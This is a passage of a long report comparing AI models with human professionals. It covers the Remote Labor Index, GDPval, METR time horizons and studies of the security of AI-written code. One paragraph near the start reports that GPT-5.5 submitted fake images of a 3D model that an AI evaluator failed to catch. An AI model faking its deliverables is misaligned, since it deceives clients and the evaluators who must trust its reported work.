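| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best result rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the July figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update by the Center for AI Safety.

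Both better models and changes to the test setup contributed to the rise. By July, a second agent played a demanding client, checking the work and sending it back for correction. The agents also had up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22.

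The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fakes only by opening the model. Automation rates from AI evaluators may therefore be far too high.

Little of the index concerns software. Its 23 types of work include video, architecture, graphic design and music. They also include web and game development, but the researchers left out mobile and desktop apps, software testing, and back-end development (programming the servers behind a website). In the original study, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment. That may be enough time to see whether a web game works and looks professional, but not to judge whether another developer could maintain its code.

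Even the early agents did better at programming than their overall scores suggest. They succeeded at some interactive charts that needed only code, while many of their failures involved sound, images or 3D models. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% could therefore be well below its success rate on the kinds of freelance programming in the index, though it might also be well above its rate on the kinds the index leaves out.

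The human standard is also stricter than it looks, because the researchers kept only projects that the freelancer had completed successfully, which sets the human success rate at 100%. A second freelancer with the same instructions would sometimes produce work that a client liked less, just as METR's maintainers rejected some merged code. If second freelancers succeeded at a hypothetical rate of 70%, Claude Fable 5.2's adjusted score would be 41.3/70, or 59%.

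### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses blind review and covers a wider range of professions. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, and the researchers used 220 of these for the main comparison. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and their employers had included Apple, Boeing and Goldman Sachs.

Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the unlabelled human and AI versions. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models' work was recognisable. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, for example, and Grok's work sometimes included its name.

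The best model in the October 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's product. Experts rated its work as better than or equal to the human version 47.6% of the time, which is slightly below parity. Two equally good professionals would each win half the time if there were no ties. If 10% of comparisons were ties, each would win 45% and so win or tie 55%.

An automation rate of 47.6% on the Remote Labor Index would mean something different, because its evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, while GDPval's experts choose the version they prefer. On GDPval, a usable report can therefore lose to a better one. When other experts reviewed a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They judged about 29% of these losses bad or worse, including about 3% that could have caused serious harm. In about 23% of cases, they thought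 GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

Such disagreement was common. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50% agreement. The average over hundreds of comparisons is still useful, but one expert's verdict on a single piece of work is not very reliable.

Reviewing also takes time, which can cancel out most of a model's speed advantage. GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 took roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster, but an expert needed another 109 minutes to check the result. GPT-5's work beat the human version 39% of the time. If the professional had to redo the task in the other 61% of cases, the average total would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. This estimate somewhat understates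 the speedup, since it assumes people redo even work that was good enough to use.

Software developers are one of the 44 occupations in GDPval and account for five of its 220 tasks, or about 2%. The researchers collected nine judgments per task for each model, so the 45 judgments of a model's software work cover only five tasks. The tasks also come with complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what it needed to know. Developers often have to start from a bug report that is just as incomplete.

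A model can also score well overall but be weak at programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields but described it as bad at software engineering. The paper also criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy instead of by where the best models are likely to be most useful.

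### One employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, judged AI models by the standard it expects of its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that the institute's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% on the institute's scoring guide.

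The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for employees. These results are among the newest to compare frontier models with a professional standard, but they cover the work of one research institute, not a software team.

An average of 65% also doesn't mean that a model finished 65% of the jobs. It could get most of the points for a research plan and still leave out a step the plan can't work without. Employees might not get full marks either if colleagues scored their work without knowing who had done it, so the right comparison for the 65% is the employees' average on the same scoring guide.

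## How much does the human's knowledge of the project matter?

Someone who knows a project well can be many times faster on it than a skilled newcomer. In a small experiment by METR, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues. METR's time horizons compare models with people like those contractors, so a model with a five-hour horizon may match much less than five hours of a maintainer's work.

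### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long people need to do them. It isn't the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

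METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. The ordinary mean would be five, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt.

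A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for tasks of each length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and that probability is 50%.

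For example, suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task. Real models showed a similar pattern, succeeding 80% of the time on tasks a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizon.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

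### Who the humans are

The paid humans have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, asks them to work quickly, and records their screens to prevent cheating. The original paper reports more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own employees did the tasks that take less than a minute, and researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

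These people are much more skilled than the average software engineer, Kwa and colleagues think, which makes the tasks look shorter. But unlike ordinary developers, they have never seen the code before, which makes the tasks look longer. Nobody has a random sample of developers to compare them with, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know about their work that is neither in the instructions nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may recognise a bug because a similar one appeared last year, know which file to open, and know whether the team would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designs its tasks to need little of this knowledge. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

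### Contractors against maintainers

To see how much context matters in real work, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from a code base that METR's staff used for data analysis. Maintainers had already resolved the issues as part of their work. The researchers split one issue that described two separate jobs, and contractors attempted four of the resulting six jobs.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Score for contractor's work |
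|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that stopped with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

A maintainer gave each result a score of 1 if the project could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 if it needed small changes first. In total, the contractors spent 356 minutes on jobs that took maintainers 35 minutes, about ten times as long.

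If the same ratios applied to METR's other tasks, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer 17 to 60 minutes. A model with a five-hour horizon would then have an even chance of completing a task that takes a maintainer an hour or less.

The AI models GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tried the jobs. Their success rates were roughly as expected from the contractors' times, but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. None of the models managed to add the comments in about 30 attempts, although the job took a maintainer only five minutes.

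Contractors often had to look up what the project's tools did. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real code base. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at handling that context, so the match with contractors' times may no longer hold.

Knowing the project also makes it quicker to check someone else's work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, compared with 8 minutes for contractors, and the maintainers' scores agreed with each other much more closely. But on a job that a maintainer could do in five minutes, even 3.5 minutes of checking can be more time than the model saves. If the model succeeds half the time and the maintainer redoes its failures, the maintainer spends an average of 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6 minutes.

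### Why five issues can't settle the ratio

The range of 5 to 18 comes from only four pairs of times, all from one code base. People of similar ability often differ twofold in how long they take on the same task, so we can't tell from one contractor's time how much of the delay came from being new to the project. The contractor on the statistical job hadn't produced mergeable work, so the true ratio for that job was probably higher than 5.5. Another contractor worked on a slightly different version of the job.

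Three of the four jobs took a maintainer about five minutes, so small timing errors would change the ratios a lot. If a five-minute job really took four minutes, a ratio of 16 would become 20.

More importantly, the ratio may be much smaller for long jobs. In the experiment, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These delays are fairly similar, even though one job took the maintainer four times as long as the others. Perhaps a newcomer needs about 80 minutes to set up the project and learn how it works, then proceeds at close to a maintainer's pace. The next table shows how the ratio would change for longer tasks.

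| Contractor's time | Maintainer's time if contractors take 5 to 18 times as long | Maintainer's time if contractors lose 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 to 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 hours | 17 to 60 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 12 hours | 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes |

Another check by Kwa and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a fixed delay. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four issues estimated at less than 15 minutes and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR uses for that category. But on two issues estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours each, close to METR's figure of two hours for that category.

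Two long issues are very little evidence, and the delay must vary between projects. Kwa and colleagues note that new junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. Redesigning how a large system stores its data might require understanding most of that system first, while adding a button might not. So the gap between newcomers and maintainers depends on how much of the project a job requires them to understand, as well as how long the job is.

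Even on METR's self-contained tasks, people need time to get started. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that took two minutes, but above 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

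### When the paid humans fail

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. Kwa and colleagues count 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks as successful, or about half. Suppose two more people tried the four-hour task from the earlier example, which others had finished in two and eight hours, and both gave up. The task would still count as four hours long. But if they had kept going and finished in 16 hours each, the geometric mean of all four times would be eight hours. Leaving out failures can therefore make tasks look too short and understate what models can do, while using newcomers makes tasks look longer.

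The same method can also give a time horizon for the humans. Theirs was about 1.5 hours, meaning that they failed about half the time on tasks of that length, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a longer horizon of about 110 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low, partly because METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Someone stuck on a difficult task could often earn more by guessing or moving on to an easier one. Others lacked the right expertise or stopped for unclear reasons. An employee who has to fix a bug before a release usually can't drop it for an easier job, so these failures probably overstate how often professionals fail at work.

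Some of the human failures must reflect the difficulty of the tasks, so even better-paid people wouldn't always succeed. A model that succeeds on half of a set of five-hour tasks therefore shouldn't be compared with an imaginary contractor who completes all of them. METR would need to pay a new group to keep trying to find out how much of the failure rate came from its payment scheme.

### Comparing reliability with reliability

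*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes using the human failures instead of setting them aside. It would replace METR's measure, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, with the length at which the model becomes less reliable than the paid humans.

The method fits one curve to the model's results and another to the humans', then finds where they cross. With METR's formula, the two success rates are equal when:

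log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

The model has horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and the humans have horizon h₂ and slope β₂. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes and the humans' was 98, but the humans' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, and the post's figures imply roughly these success rates:

| Task length | Paid humans | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
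| 30 minutes | 66% | 78% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 57% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was at least as reliable as the paid humans on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% METR horizon. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the METR horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the crossing point would reach one month in December 2026, but the METR horizon would not reach one month until November 2030.

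The case for the new measure is that nobody knows whether people could achieve a 50% success rate on very long tasks of this kind. If their rate also falls as tasks get longer, a fixed 50% standard may require more of a model than people can manage. A model could then be better than people at every length and still have a limited METR horizon.

But the crossing point becomes very unstable when the two slopes are similar, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Each doubling of task length cut the paid humans' odds of success by about 32% and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 33%. The formula therefore puts Claude's crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that figure literally.

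It also recalculates the result for a hypothetical group of more persistent people who succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Claude's crossing point then drops to 35.9 minutes. The model's results are the same in both calculations, so the entire drop comes from changing the human baseline. METR's doubts about its payment scheme are a serious problem for this measure, which depends directly on how often people gave up.

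The post replies that the date when models overtake people is less sensitive to human success rates. It uses a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The original human data put the overtaking date in September 2026. If people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, it would move to late December, and if they succeeded on 80%, to April 2027. However, the choice between an exponential and a hyperbolic curve depends heavily on which early models the analysis includes, and all three dates require extending the human curve far beyond the tasks people attempted.

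A commenter on the post objected that the models' slopes didn't improve consistently from release to release. The post's author agreed that the slopes were noisy but found a statistically significant trend among OpenAI's models. The commenter also suspected that Claude's extreme result came from unexpected failures on fairly short tasks. Such failures flatten the fitted curve, which can raise its predictions for long tasks and push the crossing point further out, so a model could score better on this measure by getting worse at short tasks.

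The proposal shows more convincingly that Claude Opus 4.5 was, on average, at least as reliable as METR's paid humans across the task lengths they attempted. It doesn't show that the model was as reliable as motivated professionals, let alone maintainers working on their own code.

### RE-Bench gives everyone eight hours

RE-Bench, the experiment with 61 experts on AI research tasks, avoids some of these problems by fixing the time and measuring the quality of the result. One of its seven tasks is to minimize the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples) without changing what the script does. METR told the experts to get the best score they could in eight hours, so they had less reason to stop early.

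The experts were also new to each task's code, but this probably mattered less than it did for the five-minute jobs. If learning the code took 80 minutes of their eight hours, they would still have six hours and 40 minutes left. But an engineer who had worked on the same script for months might have started with better ideas about why it was slow.

For the time-horizon calculations, Kwa and colleagues count a model as successful on a RE-Bench task if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. By this standard, o3 succeeded 40% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%. Some of the experts must also have scored below that average. If about half of them fell short, o3 would have been fairly close to a typical expert by spring 2025.

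The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. A newer pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests how large this effect could be. People spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight.

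### How long are the horizons now?

The next table gives 50% horizons as METR or later reports stated them.

| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | March 2025 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

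The estimates don't all come from the same set of tasks. METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally, because there were few very long tasks and researchers had more often guessed their lengths than measured them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable" with those tasks.

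Measuring longer tasks properly would take many hours of human work. Two people each attempting 50 tasks of 32 hours would need 3,200 hours in total, more than all the human attempts in the original paper took combined. Long tasks also require more patience, so more people would probably give up.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report by the news site The Information. The figure is probably a good guide to the scale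 of the improvement, but the human times for the longest tasks are partly estimates.

The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. But this task may depend heavily on knowing exactly what kind of test METR needs, as its staff do, so an outside expert might have struggled too.

The gap between test tasks and work inside a company also appears to remain large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' METR horizons, extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

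Missing context could account for some of that difference, since employees know their own systems much better than the models do at first. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are well above the highest in METR's experiment with contractors. Errors in the extrapolation may also contribute, and real work is messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. Each additional kind lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, even after adjusting for length. The average task had about three kinds, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

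## Is AI-written code less secure than what people write?

The best-known figures come from tests that didn't include any people, so they can't be used to compare AI-written code with human code. Veracode, a company that sells security-scanning tools, reported in October 2026 that AI models left a security flaw in 38% of its coding tasks, but it gave no figure for developers doing the same tasks. A few experiments from 2022 did include people, but the AI tools they tested are now far out of date. In the newer study of matched functions, Claude Opus 4.8's code had security findings more often than human code did.

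### What Veracode measures

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. Every function has a safe and an unsafe solution, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode runs its own static-analysis tool on the answers.

In 2025, Veracode reported that more than 100 models had chosen the unsafe solution 45% of the time (Security Today, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*, 2025). A year later the rate was still 44% (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average share of safe answers had risen to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, with 73% each.

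*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results for each of the four kinds of flaw in the test.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Safe answers, July 2026 | Safe answers, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Read protected data | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Send commands to the program's database | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
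| Log injection | Write false entries in the program's records | 12% | 12.6% |

Models gave safe answers about 86% of the time for the first two flaws and about 15% of the time for the last two, so the overall rate depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose.

It also doesn't measure how much AI-written code is vulnerable, although the spring update claims that nearly half of it is. Much ordinary code, such as a function that adds up a restaurant bill, gives no opportunity to make any of these four mistakes.

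Veracode thinks models do well when they can recognise a familiar pattern and badly when they have to follow data through a program. For example, a programmer can prevent SQL injection by using a standard kind of database query that keeps the user's text separate from the commands, but to prevent log injection, they have to know whether text came from a user and whether another part of the program has already cleaned it.

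### How much have the models improved?

The rise from 56% to 62% may overstate the improvement. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise could come from adding strong new models. The results for the four flaws rose by an average of only 1.2 percentage points.

Those four results also average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%. Vonk suggests the gap may exist because some flaws had more tasks than others. But Veracode said in the spring that each flaw had five tasks in each language, so all four should count equally unless the company has since changed the test.

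A more likely explanation is that the breakdowns include additional, probably older models. In the July report, large models averaged 53% safe answers, and medium and small models averaged 51%. The overall average for those models can't be above 53%, but the headline figure was 56%.

The record score is also uncertain. Veracode's October announcement says 73% beat a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. If each model attempted every task once, both scores could be the same result, 58 safe answers out of 80 (72.5%). The standard 95% confidence interval for that result is 62% to 81%, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

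### What a control group would add

To compare models with people, Veracode would need a control group of developers who did the same tasks with the same instructions and without AI. The models' 38% would be a good result if those developers left flaws in 50% of their answers, but a bad one if they left flaws in only 20%.

The human rate might be high. Veracode acknowledges that following data through a program is difficult "even for humans". A developer who saw only one short function might also assume that another part of the program had checked the input. This could happen often with log injection, where the models do worst.

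Models also learned to program partly from flawed human code. Veracode notes that public code contains thousands of database queries vulnerable to SQL injection. It suspects that old code explains why models do badly in Java, where only 31% of answers were safe in October, compared with 57% to 64% in the other languages. If so, the developers who wrote that old Java code might have scored badly on the same tasks.

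### The 40% figure and Copilot's first tests

Another common claim, that about 40% of AI-written code is vulnerable, comes from an even older test without a control group. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a developer types, on programming tasks that invite serious security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable.

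*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) later repeated part of the test. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. This is evidence that Copilot improved, but the study again had no human result for comparison.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tried to supply a human baseline. They cite a report by the security company Synopsys that found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 code bases. A whole code base is much longer than the programs in Copilot's test and so has more room for mistakes, which makes the 81% hard to compare with Copilot's 40%.

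Asare and colleagues instead looked at particular places where developers had made a security mistake. They picked 153 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects from a public collection, choosing ones that a developer had fixed by changing a single block of code. For each, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue from that point.

The researchers compared Copilot's first suggestion with the original vulnerable code and with the later fix. If the suggestion matched neither exactly, three graduate students judged whether it was close enough to either version, without knowing which one was vulnerable.

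| Copilot's suggestion | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the vulnerability | 51 | 33.3% |
| Matched the fix | 39 | 25.5% |
| Did neither | 63 | 41.2% |

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers because it repeated only a third of their mistakes. But among the 90 suggestions they could classify, 57% repeated the original mistake. They also didn't check any of the suggestions for other vulnerabilities, so the share of unsafe code could be much higher than a third.

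### Why testing only human failures is misleading

A more serious problem with the conclusion is that the study included only cases where a developer had failed, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. Another developer in the same situation would sometimes have got it right.

Suppose developers and a model do the same 1,000 tasks and are equally good at security. Both make a security mistake on 40% of the tricky tasks and 1% of the ordinary ones.

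| Tasks | Number | Tasks where a developer failed | Of those, tasks where the model also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricky | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 9 | about 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | about 16 |

If researchers test the model only on the 49 tasks where developers failed, it fails on about 33% of them. This makes the model look three times as safe as the developers, even though both fail on 4.9% of all 1,000 tasks. The 33% also greatly overstates how often the model fails in everyday use.

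The example's numbers were chosen to match Copilot's 33%, so the match doesn't show that Copilot was as good as the developers. With other numbers, a better or worse model could get the same result. The study therefore shows that Copilot often avoided a known human mistake, but not whether it made fewer mistakes than people.

Two other differences could have affected the result in opposite directions. Copilot's prompt included only the part of the file before the gap, while the developers could know the whole project. But the missing code may have been in Copilot's training data. In 66 of the 153 cases, its suggestion exactly matched either the vulnerable code or the fix.

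The results also varied by type of mistake. When the mistake was a failure to check input properly, Copilot never produced the fix, and every suggestion the researchers could classify repeated the vulnerability. It did better at avoiding integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space set aside for it.

### People with and without an assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, randomly assigned participants to work with or without Codex, the OpenAI model on which Copilot was based. The final groups had 33 people with the assistant and 14 in the control group. About 85% of the participants were students and the rest were professionals. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

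The analysis covers five short tasks. Two of the researchers examined each answer by hand and judged whether it was secure.

| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a piece of text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so others can verify its origin | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
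| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. Many accepted working code without checking whether it was safe. On the encryption task, for example, the assistant gave one participant code that left out an authentication tag, which would let the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag wasn't necessary and submitted the code.

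The assistant also seems to have made people overconfident. On every task, participants who had it rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything it had suggested.

The experiment was small, however, with only 14 people in the control group, so one person's answer changes that group's result by seven percentage points. After adjustment for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer across all tasks were about 47% lower with the assistant (p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). None of the differences on individual tasks was significant in the adjusted analysis, which also corrected for multiple comparisons.

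The paper's database results are also inconsistent. In the text, 7% of the control group gave answers that were open to SQL injection, but in the results table the figure is 21%. Among participants with the assistant, it was 36%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant if the 7% figure is right, but not if the 21% figure is. The experiment is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence that Codex made these participants' code less secure.

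### Why a similar experiment found little difference

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) also compared people with and without an AI assistant. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, those with the assistant made only 10% more security bugs. Perry and colleagues consider this result inconclusive.

The programming language may explain much of the disagreement. Sandoval and colleagues tested only C, which was also the only language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. Participants in the Perry study never copied the assistant's C code directly, partly because it often answered in JavaScript or Go instead. They used the assistant so little for C that it couldn't have made their code much better or worse.

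Sandoval and colleagues also used a weaker version of Codex, with settings that participants couldn't change. Perry and colleagues let participants change the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. On most tasks, participants who didn't change it wrote insecure answers more often, but they may also have had less experience with such tools, which could explain the difference.

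Both experiments measured how an assistant affects the people who use it, while Pearce and Asare measured code that Copilot wrote alone. A model could write safer code than most people and still make a good developer's work less safe if the developer stopped checking the model's code. So a result from one kind of study can't confirm or refute a result from the other.

### How secure is unaided human work?

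The control group in Perry and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how secure people's code is without AI. Averaged over the five tasks, only 31% of their answers were secure, and 27% were both secure and fully correct. The researchers had told them they would be solving "security-related programming problems", so they had a reason to think about security, whereas Veracode gives the models it tests no such hint.

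Both tests include database tasks, which allows a very rough comparison. Of the control group's 14 answers, seven were secure and either one or three were open to SQL injection, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. The researchers couldn't judge the rest, so between 70% and 88% of the answers they could judge were secure. In Veracode's October test, models gave secure answers to 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks.

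On this evidence, current models are in about the same range as a small group made up mostly of students. However, the tasks were different, and ten or fewer human answers are far too few to show whether models or people do better. The comparison also doesn't cover cross-site scripting and log injection, the flaws models are worst at avoiding, because Perry and colleagues have no usable human results for them. They dropped a task on displaying a user's text in a browser because the instructions were too vague.

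In the adjusted analysis, people who had never taken a security class had about 48% lower odds of a secure answer than those who had, close to the 47% reduction for using the assistant. The result for security classes only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that the choice of human baseline could matter as much as whether AI is used. A model might write more secure code than developers who have never studied security, but less secure code than those who have.

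Larger studies of phone apps also show that insecure code was common before AI assistants. Perry and colleagues cite one study in which 15.4% of Android apps contained code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities. Another study found that 95% of Android apps had vulnerabilities because developers had misused cryptographic tools.

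These percentages can't be compared with a model's failure rate on short tasks, because one mistake is enough to make a whole app vulnerable. Suppose a developer, human or AI, makes a security mistake in 5% of the functions that need protection. If the mistakes are independent, an app with 60 such functions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

But the Stack Overflow study does show that a realistic human baseline includes copied code. Developers without an AI assistant often search the web and copy what they find, so an employer who bans AI tools may get more copied code as well as more original work. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, some people in the control group found the safe way to check a file's location by searching online.

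The result also depends on how the code is checked. Perry and colleagues cite a secure-programming contest in which vulnerabilities came more often from misunderstanding a security concept than from a slip in the code. Static-analysis tools mostly look for slips, so a company that used one to compare people with a model could miss the most common kind of human vulnerability, and perhaps many of the model's.

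### Agents on tasks built from real vulnerabilities

Newer tests of coding agents use larger tasks. Kadam describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete back-end programs that researchers then attack. The attacks succeeded on around half of each model's working programs. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it proves that the vulnerability is real, but a program that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

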